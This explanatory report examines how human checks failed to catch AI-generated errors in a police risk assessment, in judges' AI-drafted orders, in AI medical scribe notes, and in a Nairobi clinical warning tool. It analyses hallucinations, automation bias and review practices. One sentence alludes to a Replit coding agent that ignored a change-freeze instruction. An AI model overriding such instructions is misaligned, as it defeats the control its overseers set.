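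An accurate report might still have supported a ban. MPs accepted that the risk was real, and the force had high-confidence intelligence of calls within local communities to "arm themselves" before the match. The case for a ban would then have been to protect Maccabi fans, and the group could have compared it with other measures, such as bringing them in by coach under police escort. Instead, the written report exaggerated the threat from the fans and presented them as the main danger.

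### How CAST examines an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for investigating why controls did not prevent a loss that has already happened. Nancy Leveson developed it as the counterpart of STPA, which is used to find hazards before anything goes wrong. CAST is meant to keep investigators from stopping at a single cause, such as Copilot or the person who used it.

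Investigators begin by identifying the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety constraint that should have held. They list the events without assigning blame and draw the control structure. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did and which beliefs made its actions seem sensible. They then look for weaknesses that affected several controllers at once, such as poor communication or a change in the work over time. Their recommendations address the structure as well as the individual mistakes.

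Neither the inspectorate nor the MPs used CAST, but they established many of the facts it requires. The choice of loss, hazard, constraint and control structure in the next paragraph is a reconstruction, as are the later explanations described as inferences.

The loss was of public trust in a decision about who could attend a match. The hazard was an advisory group basing its decision on a misleading risk assessment. A suitable constraint would require someone other than the author to trace every factual claim to its source before the group receives the assessment. The advisory group is at the top of the control structure because it can accept, question or reject what the police recommend. Below it are the force's senior officers, then the silver commander who wrote the report, then the intelligence staff. Copilot is at the bottom, as one of several sources those staff consulted.

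#### Who should have checked the report

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that should have validated the material. Cooke found that some of the information in the report had not passed through this structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force appears to have approved it.

The advisory group also had an opportunity to challenge the police. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group might place on it. MPs concluded that the group still challenged the police too little, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke put more emphasis on how officers presented their case, which he thought left members little option but to agree.

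These findings suggest that each level relied on another. The group treated the police as the experts on intelligence, and senior officers may have assumed that the report's contents had already been validated. Rasmussen described the same weakness in safeguards that depend on what people in other departments have done.

An outside review did not supply what was missing either. Guildford had asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to review the force's intelligence and decisions, and he told MPs that the unit had supported both. The review is dated 21 October, three days before the group considered the written report.

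#### How material bypassed the intelligence structure

Cooke's letter does not explain why the author left the intelligence structure out, so the two explanations here are inferences. The author may have been short of time, since the force had at most eight days between the first decision and the second meeting. The Copilot result may also have passed for established fact, because the report drew on material collected throughout the force's planning and the result had been available to the silver commander for seven weeks.

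How the claim reached the report is clearer. Someone emailed a search result to the commander who later wrote the report, and nothing prevented an unvalidated claim from going into the final document. The validation step was only a procedure, much as the change freeze at Replit was only an instruction to the coding agent.

The force should also have considered that there might have been no match when a national database showed nothing relevant. JOE quotes Guildford's explanation that officers first searched the system that football officers across the country use for reports of earlier matches, and turned to the web when they found nothing. Gizmodo reports that West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, which any list of past fixtures would have shown.

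Microsoft told Gizmodo that it could not reproduce the error. A later test of Copilot might therefore have missed it, but checking the report would have caught the false claim regardless of how it arose.

The figure of 5,000 officers is the best evidence that the gap did not depend on AI. According to Guildford, it was a commander's estimate, and it reached the advisory group as fact by the same route as the West Ham match. Banning AI alone would still leave a force exposed to errors like this.

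#### How confirmation bias acted

The inspectorate defines *confirmation bias* as a tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes, as reported in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026). Somebody who accepted a story about violent fans because it fitted the plan would be showing confirmation bias, whether the story came from a chatbot or a colleague. Accepting the West Ham match because Copilot had produced it would instead be automation bias.

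Cooke concluded that confirmation bias affected both the force's choice of a ban and how strongly it argued for one. The pattern of errors supports his conclusion, because seven of the eight exaggerate the disorder in Amsterdam or Maccabi fans' part in it, and careless mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. This evidence is only suggestive, since Cooke was giving examples and may have picked the most serious.

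The documents the force already held are stronger evidence. Although a misunderstanding during the English-language call with the Dutch could account for some errors, the force had assessed official Dutch reports that correctly described what happened to the man in the canal and the officer's hearing loss. The written report contradicted them on both points.

The force had also consulted few people who might have disagreed. It spoke to police in the Netherlands but apparently not to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently. It consulted a national Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for the local community. It did not approach local Jewish representatives until after it had recommended the ban. MPs concluded that this limited the force's access to information that could have challenged its view. Neither inquiry found evidence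 that antisemitism motivated the recommendation.

The order of events probably made the bias worse. By the time the silver commander wrote the report, the force had recommended a ban, the group had agreed to it and ministers had publicly attacked it. The commander was therefore probably collecting reasons for a decision already made. This is an inference, but it fits the MPs' finding that evidence was "selected partially in order to justify the ban".

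#### Why leaders did not know about Copilot

MPs first asked about AI on 1 December. According to the transcript of that session, the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), one MP suggested to Guildford that the force had done an AI search and copied the result into the report. He answered "not at all" and attributed the West Ham claim to "social media scraping". On 6 January he told the committee "We do not use AI" and said officers had simply googled the match. He also told inspectors that the force had used no AI in preparing the report, but another interviewee contradicted him.

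Guildford learned about the Copilot search on 9 January, and three days later he wrote to correct his evidence and apologise. The MPs found that he had not intentionally misled them, because nobody had told him about the search. They also found that others in the force knew by 6 January and should have briefed him, and they criticised him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" after the first question.

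In CAST's terms, Guildford had a wrong process model. He believed that his force did not use AI, and no feedback corrected him. According to evidence that the MPs saw, staff used Copilot without authorisation and did not at first tell him. The lack of authorisation may have been why they didn't tell him, since people who use a tool without permission have a reason to keep quiet about it. A leader who thinks nobody uses AI also has no reason to ask which claims came from it. A rule that allowed searches with Copilot but required staff to label the results might have given senior officers better information.

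The published evidence is not enough to describe the case as drift or normalisation of deviance. The inquiries have not published how often staff had used Copilot before September 2025, or how often earlier reports had gone without validation. The description would fit if investigators found a series of unvalidated reports that had caused no trouble, and supervisors who knew about them.

### Suspending Copilot and repairing the check

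Guildford had retired by 19 January. The Jewish Chronicle reported that his temporary replacement, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force to avoid further hallucinations. This was a sensible emergency measure because the force did not know what else staff had taken from the tool. It removed one source of false claims but did not address how unchecked claims from other sources could reach an advisory group.

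The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, and most of it concerns safety advisory groups across the country. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes 36 recommendations in addition to a call for a government review. Several concern AI:

- The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should update its guidance on intelligence to cover AI.
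- Chief constables should put robust quality checks around risk assessments and intelligence products that staff prepare with AI.
- New guidance for advisory groups, due by the end of 2026, should tell members to declare their use of AI and have a person verify anything it generates.

A duty to declare AI use would have given Guildford the information he lacked. The quality checks are more useful if they cover every risk assessment. If they apply only when someone declares AI use, they will miss a commander's guess and also AI material that staff do not declare, as happened here.

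A force could meet the constraint by attaching a source list to each report. The list would give the origin of every factual claim and the name of a second person who had checked it. For the West Ham match, the origin would have been a Copilot search, with no match record to confirm it. The entry for 5,000 officers would have read "estimate". Guildford described the report as eight or nine pages long, so the list would have taken hours rather than weeks. The force could then use the share of checked claims as a drift indicator.

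### The conduct investigation

The police conduct watchdog opened its own investigation in January 2026. IOPC (2026) said it would examine how the force obtained the information and what checks were in place. It also said the force had referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI.

On 26 August the watchdog announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. It saw an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct, the more serious category, and it notified the other two, both senior officers, of possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The watchdog said Guildford may have failed to ensure enough scrutiny of the report.

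None of this is a finding, and the watchdog will decide whether anyone has a case to answer when the investigation ends. It has said that the notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

A conduct investigation and a CAST analysis can use the same documents and reach different kinds of conclusion. The watchdog has to decide whether each person met the standards of their job. Even if it cleared all five, the report would still have bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and findings against them would not make the next report safer if their successors worked in the same way. Cooke wrote that his role was to inspect the force's effectiveness, not to investigate individual officers.

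### Two American judges' chambers

Two US federal judges had a similar problem with AI-assisted drafts in 2025. In July, Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misquoted earlier cases, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that misquoted a state law and named people who were not parties to the case. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation and released their replies in October.

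Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help prepare a draft. Both drafts went onto the public court record before the usual review, in which staff check the citations. Afterwards, Neals put his unwritten ban on AI into writing, and Wingate required a second clerk to review every draft and had staff attach printed copies of the cases cited.

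Each judge described a draft that went out too early and so missed a check. Senior officers had approved the police report, but the people whose job was to validate intelligence had not worked on it. Holding a document back until a final review is a good remedy for the judges' problem, but it would have helped the police only if the final reviewer had gone back to the sources.

The errors also came to light in different ways. A court order goes to lawyers on both sides, who know the case and have reason to read it closely. They reported the mistakes within weeks. The police report went to an advisory group that relied on the police for its facts. Outsiders could compare the report with the Dutch account only after someone leaked it, and the Sunday Times published doubts about it on 23 November, more than two weeks after the match.

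## AI note-taking in clinics and the doctor's signature

A medical note has fewer well-informed readers than a court order. The clinician who signs it is often the only person besides the patient who heard the whole consultation, and colleagues who read the note later usually take it as fact. In many clinics an *AI scribe* now writes the first draft, so the clinician checks a note instead of writing one.

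### From conversation to signed note

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, describe a typical visit at clinics in England. The clinician asks the patient for consent and starts recording on a computer or phone. Speech recognition software produces a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a structured note, sometimes with a referral letter. During the visit the clinician mostly talks to the patient rather than typing. Afterwards the clinician stops the recording, then reads and corrects the draft. An *integrated* scribe works inside the patient's electronic record, whereas a *stand-alone* scribe requires the clinician to copy the text into it.

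The software can make mistakes at each stage. It may transcribe the name of a medicine incorrectly, record a relative's illness as the patient's, or leave out a symptom when it summarises. The note the clinician receives reads just as fluently with these errors as without them.

Regulators rely heavily on the clinician to find errors in AI-written notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, report that in Great Britain a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, and that this classification depends on a clinician reviewing the summary. The guidance dates from July 2026. In April 2025, NHS England had told organisations to treat such scribes as Class 1 medical devices. In Australia, a scribe becomes a medical device if it adds a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state. The US regulator was still consulting on generative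 AI in medical devices in August 2026.

NHS England also requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and keep auditing their own notes. None of the three countries has a standard way to measure that rate.

### What three scribes got wrong

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and got 565 notes, because one product wrote two versions of each note. The consultations were 57 recorded British sessions between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American visits, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote, so none of the notes came from live care.

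A language model searched every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 findings amount to roughly 265 distinct errors, because several searches could find the same one. At least one verified error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%).

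| What happened in the consultation | What the note recorded |
|---|---|
| On the telephone, the clinician said that an examination was not possible. | A physical examination, with a description of the rash |
| A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. | A definite allergy to aspirin |
| The doctor recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. | 500 mg up to four times a day, which is half the dose |
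| The clinic still had to arrange a heart tracing. | A heart tracing performed that day |
| The doctor suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed to a wrist brace. | A thumb splint applied |

The false aspirin allergy could lead staff to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. If nobody corrected it, it could carry over from the record into later drafts, as with the false penicillin allergy in the discharge-letter example.

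Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls, in ten consultations altogether. Fox and colleagues do not calculate a rate because they had no reliable count of how many of the other consultations were remote.

The products received only the consultation, not the patient's record. Some invented a name or sex for the patient, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. A scribe connected to a real record might avoid these mistakes, and excluding them lowers the share of flawed notes to 24.8%. The share also differed between the recorded British consultations (43.4%) and one set of the team's own scenarios (13.5%), so the overall figure does not estimate how often scribes fail in ordinary practice.

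The audit had no notes written by clinicians for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe supplier that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits. Doctors' own notes are evidently an imperfect standard for judging the AI drafts that replace them.

### How the review instruction changed the error rate

The two models checking the possible errors had a strict instruction to refute each one if they could defensibly do so. To see how much this mattered, Fox and colleagues gave 1,295 possible errors from 115 notes back to one of the models with a lenient instruction. It had to keep any error, however minor, that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record. The notes and transcripts stayed the same.

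The model verified 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one verified failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. When the model from the other developer reviewed the same notes under the strict instruction, it found failures in 54.8% of them, compared with 27.8% for the first model.

None of these is the true rate, because what counts as a verified failure depends partly on what the reviewer considers worth correcting. Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which findings the models had accepted. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be errors. Clinicians may apply a more lenient standard than the models did for what counts as an error, or they may tend to agree with any reported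 error.

The strict instruction also affected which kinds of error the models confirmed. A reviewer can check an invented fact against the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The models confirmed 24.6% of possible inventions but only 6.1% of possible omissions. Omissions therefore made up 23.1% of the audit's findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers.

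When a hospital compares two suppliers' error rates, any difference could easily come from the reviewers rather than the products. It would be better to put the same consultations through both products and judge the notes in the same way. If the hospital repeats the audit each year, it also has to keep the reviewing model and its instruction fixed, or a change in the audit could be mistaken for a change in the scribe's performance.

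Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools for AI. Their finding that error rates mean little without a published evaluation method suits the company's business. But they did not use a Composo product to measure the errors, and they released their instructions and findings for others to check.

### Clinicians who speak for the scribe

The audit fed the same words to every product, but clinicians in a real clinic can change what they say. Cresswell and colleagues saw this happen during a pilot of an integrated scribe in general practices and hospital clinics across two counties in the English Midlands between May and September 2025. They interviewed 45 people, including clinicians, secretaries, managers and suppliers, and watched 16 hours of consultations. They collected evidence before the pilot sites started and again about a month later.

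Clinicians began to say their reasoning and observations aloud so that the scribe would record them. One GP spoke "as if there was a ghost in the room" and felt more robotic. Some thought this was good practice, while others found that it disrupted the conversation. Speaking this way may make drafts more accurate than a test with old recordings would suggest, but a test of the product alone would not show how the habit affects the patient's visit.

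In the pilot, clinicians and secretaries also spent time removing irrelevant detail, restructuring summaries and adding missing doses. A count of errors would not measure this work, which offset the time the scribe was supposed to save. The secretaries may not have heard the consultation, so doctor and secretary could each rely on the other to check the note, as people did in the police case.

Some problems appeared only when someone used the note later. One GP said it took five minutes to read the AI note of the last consultation, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. A few users found that AI summaries did not help them remember the patient the way their own notes did.

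None of the participants supported a full rollout of the integrated system at that stage, although most remained cautiously optimistic. The pilot was short, many participants had used a rival scribe, and all the clinicians were confident with technology. Less enthusiastic staff might have had more trouble with the system or stopped using it.

Before the pilot, many clinicians in the region were already using stand-alone scribes informally, and suppliers were offering free access to build demand. A hospital that tested only the product it had bought would learn nothing about the others its staff use.

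### What edits and complaints reveal

An organisation can see how much of each draft its clinicians change, but the amount of editing does not show why they change it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used an AI scribe in outpatient clinics, most of them for more than 50 visits. In interviews of about 45 minutes, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of edits and asked about the reasons for them.

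Seventeen of the 30 talked about correcting factual errors, 25 mentioned adding detail for their specialty, 25 mentioned legal or billing requirements, and 26 wanted the note to be more professional or quicker to read. A heavily edited draft may therefore be accurate but badly suited to the clinic. An edit can also remove something useful. *What do clinicians edit*, a related analysis of 200 notes, found that clinicians often shortened, moved or deleted details of patients' social circumstances, such as their transport needs.

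Some of the factual errors came from the clinic setting. In one case, a nurse came in to discuss a chemotherapy order for another patient, and the scribe included the conversation in the note. In another, the draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. A test recording of one doctor and one patient would contain neither problem. Clinicians also described drafts that stated a possible diagnosis as definite, which could mislead the next doctor even though the scribe had recorded the disease's name correctly.

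Doctors differ greatly in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot in working clinics, 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data had no edits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A manager could not tell from the 1.9% figure whether the drafts suited that doctor or the doctor was barely reading them.

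Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that doctors at a large California hospital system submitted through their scribe app. The researchers grouped similar comments by computer and inspected the groups by hand. They also read survey responses from 279 doctors, many of whom used other scribe products.

The app had covered 50,123 visits by 470 doctors. Only 467 visits (0.93%) produced a written comment, all from 55 doctors. After the researchers removed groups of comments unrelated to safety, 18.5% of the remaining comments concerned medicines, including wrong names, doses and instructions. Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, but that group seems to reflect one specialist who commented often.

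Hospitals can learn from these comments about needs that a general test might omit, such as a sleep clinic's telephone number or detailed instructions for reducing a dose. They cannot use the comments to calculate an error rate, because doctors may correct a mistake without reporting it. A fall in complaints would not show that the scribe had improved, because doctors might have stopped reporting problems, just as NASA's staff reported fewer anomalies before each shuttle disaster.

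### Whether saved time goes to checking

An AI scribe could make notes safer if clinicians used some of the typing time it saves to check the draft. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, at five US institutions. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, or 10% less. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes, or 3%, and they saw an extra half a patient a week.

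The extra visits probably account for little of the saved time. If a clinician works five days a week and a visit takes 20 minutes, half a visit uses 10 of the 80 minutes saved on documentation. The results do not show how clinicians spent the other 70. Checking a draft is part of documentation, so total documentation time could fall even if clinicians checked more, provided they typed much less.

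A study of 14 emergency departments in Virginia came closer to separating the two. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with that clinician's conventional notes. It measured *active editing time*, which starts after the first draft exists and ends when the clinician signs. The median difference was 0.17 minutes, compatible with no difference.

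So these clinicians did not spend noticeably longer revising the AI's drafts than their own, although they had more reason to check the AI's. However, the measure excludes periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it could miss time spent reading a draft carefully. Clinicians also chose when to use the scribe, and they used it for only 8.6% of notes. The evidence does not support the hope that clinicians spend the saved time checking drafts, but it does not rule it out.

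### Whether review weakens over months

There seems to be no direct evidence that clinicians check AI notes less carefully as months pass. The best available figures show no decline in editing. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, examined 18 months of data from 1,295 clinicians at a large healthcare provider in Sweden and compared each clinician's first two months with the rest of the period.

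| Measure | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, for notes with edits | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Notes with no recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

The second row did not rise, as it should have if clinicians had gradually started to accept drafts unchanged. This suggests that they did not simply become complacent, but edits are only indirect evidence of how carefully they reviewed the drafts. A clinician could keep correcting the style while reading the facts less closely. Sanmark and colleagues also could not tell whether clinicians accepted the unedited notes, corrected them later in the patient's record, or threw them away.

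The setting may also have helped. Clinicians had about five hours of training, and the software made them wait for a review period before they could transfer a note. This is a stronger safeguard than a rule that clinicians should read the draft, but it doesn't ensure that they read it. Some of the study's authors work for the scribe's supplier, although a researcher without ties to the company did the statistical analysis.

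In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) looked at six evaluations of AI scribes in real clinics and found that none tracked effects on clinicians' thinking over time. Most measured time and satisfaction, which would not reveal a gradual change in their thinking.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experiments on diagnosis give better evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to judge its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

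About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which advice each doctor had received. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The average understates the effect of the planted errors, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the doctors did equally well on those three cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

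Doctors can also answer more accurately with a model's help. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% this way. Citations made them more willing to accept the model's advice, whether or not it was right. When the advice came with a source that supported it, doctors adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%. The doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the wrong answers with sources they judged supportive may also have been more convincing in other ways.

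Warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them in a trial with 72 doctors and planted errors in half of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. One group saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

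A scribe could use similar colours to mark doubtful passages, but it would have trouble marking omissions. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues found that models were good at recognising notes with added or altered content but close to chance at recognising those with missing facts. If a note that omits an allergy is marked green, the clinician might be less likely to notice the omission.

The trials also differ from signing a note in that their doctors had never met the patients. A clinician who has just finished a consultation can compare the draft with memory, which should make an invented examination easy to spot, though this becomes harder after seeing a dozen other patients. Ekstrom calls it an open question how automation bias works when the machine writes the account of the visit itself. The trials therefore give good reason to doubt that clinicians catch every error before signing,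 but they cannot show how many clinicians do catch.

### How many flawed notes get signed

If a clinic's notes fail as often as those in the audit, 313 of every 1,000 contain at least one failure. Clinicians who find and fix everything wrong in 80% of those 313 notes would still sign about 63 flawed ones, or about 157 if they do so in only 50%. Both catch rates are assumptions, since Fox and colleagues did not measure what a signing clinician would have noticed.

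The result depends on the definition of a failure as well as on the clinician:

| Failure rate taken from the audit | Flawed drafts per 1,000 | Signed with a failure if clinicians catch 80% | Signed with a failure if clinicians catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without invented identities and dates | 248 | 50 | 124 |
| Main result | 313 | 63 | 157 |
| More lenient of the two models under the strict instruction | 548 | 110 | 274 |

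An 80% catch rate for notes is also harder to reach than an 80% catch rate for individual errors, because a note can contain several errors. If a draft contains two and the clinician has an 80% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of catching both is 64%. The clinician could correct one error, feel that the review had worked, and sign the note with the other still in it.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, provides some evidence from speech recognition, an older technology. It cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%, after people reviewed the notes. The same rate may not apply to AI scribes, because a language model can produce a wrong sentence that reads well, whereas speech recognition often produces words that make no sense.

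A clinic could measure how often its clinicians catch errors in drafts by having them see actors playing patients during an ordinary clinic and review those drafts along with the rest. This would be safer than planting errors in real patients' drafts, which would be dangerous unless the software reliably removed any that the clinician missed. The clinic could also compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits. The Swedish scribe protects patients' privacy by not storing audio, so a clinic with a similar product would need some patients' permission to keep their recordings for a short time.

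Until such figures exist, clinicians can focus on the parts of the note where the audit found the most serious errors. Fox and colleagues advise them to check medicines and allergies, whether a recorded examination took place, the patient's identity if the record did not supply it, and whether the note includes the diagnosis they gave. They should also look for plans that the scribe has recorded as already carried out. A clinic that made these checks compulsory would still need to measure how long they take. Spending an extra minute and a half on each of 20 patients would add half an hour to the day, more than the 16 minutes that scribes saved in the five-site American study.

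## A clinical assistant in Nairobi: the same tool before and after a managed rollout

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that reads the patient's record during a visit and warns the clinician of possible mistakes. In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians. After a month, Penda found that these clinicians often left the most serious warnings unresolved, so it changed how it supported them.

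Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Clinical officers treat people of all ages, often with no specialist to ask.

### How AI Consult fits into a visit

The first version, from February 2024, ran only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, so it could not catch mistakes they were confident about.

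Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run by itself. When the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The answer comes back in one of three colours:

- **Green.** A tick shows that the tool has no concerns.
- **Yellow.** A bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
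- **Red.** A pop-up describes a serious concern, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before going on.

The clinician makes every decision and can acknowledge a red warning without changing anything. If the clinician changes the record, the tool runs again and the colour may change.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow warning about a baby's raised heart rate. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, had thought the baby had a cold. She listened to his heart and heard a sound that led to a diagnosis of congenital heart disease. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

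Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the warnings right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable changing it.

### How the study measured errors

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied the new version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025 (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025). Penda randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic to work with or without the tool. The study covered 57 clinicians with it, who handled 20,589 visits, and 49 without it, who handled 18,990. These add up to 39,579 visits, but the paper's abstract gives 39,849. Somebody probably swapped two digits, since OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits for the group with the tool.

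For the comparison group, the tool ran in *shadow mode*, recording its warnings without showing them. Penda could therefore count the warnings these clinicians would have seen.

A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study concerned AI. They scored the history-taking, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether there was an error only moderately more often than chance.

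The study's main results come from March and April, after an *induction period* in which clinicians got used to the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the tool than without it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
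| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, this amounted to one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits and one fewer diagnostic error in every 18. But the doctors judged only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect fuller notes rather than a change in care.

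The study did not find that patients in the AI group recovered better. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, which fewer than 40% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI, which sells the model, paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and chose the doctors who rated the visits. The doctors did not know which group each visit came from. This protects their ratings from some of OpenAI's influence, but it does not protect the choice of what to measure or emphasise.

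### Warnings left in red

Clinicians had training before the induction period, but managers did little afterwards to encourage them to use the tool. Penda tracked what it called the *left-in-red rate*:

left-in-red rate = visits in which the tool's last response on any topic was red ÷ all visits.

At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians who could see the warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as those who could not.

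Korom and colleagues give three possible reasons for a high rate: clinicians did not see the warnings, did not read them, or read them and disagreed. Penda reviewed the red warnings and found them generally sound, which made disagreement a less reassuring explanation. Its staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic and asked them for feedback. They found several practical problems:

- The tool had become slow because so many clinicians were using it at once. Engineers rewrote the software so that responses took less than three seconds on average.
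- Some warnings did not suit the clinics. The tool objected to missing blood pressure readings for children, for example, although Penda does not routinely take them.
- Some clinicians wrote up the visit later, when the patient might already have collected the medicines.

During this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red warnings advising oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the red warnings, which were designed as compulsory pop-ups, did not yet appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

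A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where shadow mode had hidden several relevant red warnings from clinicians. The clinicians were giving Penda's usual care, but an organisation that uses shadow mode should decide beforehand whether anyone will read the hidden warnings in time to act.

### What managers did from March

On 1 March Penda began what the study calls *active deployment*. Branch managers and respected colleagues in each clinic explained why the tool mattered and where it was weak, and coached people individually. Teaching sessions used real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red warning and improved the patient's care. Coaches also asked clinicians to write the record during the visit, which was a large change for some.

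Penda sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. Many were surprised by their rank. Managers praised the people and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate in the AI group fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at about 40%. Clinicians in the AI group also began to get fewer red warnings. The share of visits in which the tool's first response on any topic was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group.

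By these figures, roughly half the improvement came from avoiding red warnings and half from resolving them. Early on, about 450 of every 1,000 visits in the AI group began with a red warning and 350 to 400 ended with one. By the end, about 350 began with one and 200 ended with one. If clinicians had resolved warnings at the same rate as before, about 290 visits would have ended with one. The half-and-half split is approximate because a visit can also get a red warning after it begins.

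Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in first warnings as learning. Clinicians may have learned to practise better or to record what the tool checks for, and the colours alone do not show which.

The average also hid a group of clinicians who fell behind. In the AI group, the left-in-red rate at the 10th percentile, among the best clinicians, fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, among the worst, it rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged.

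### How much credit the coaching deserves

A change in the mix of patients would have affected both groups. So would changing the tool to issue fewer red warnings, because the same software ran in shadow mode for the comparison group. The gap between the groups must therefore have come from clinicians seeing the warnings and responding to them.

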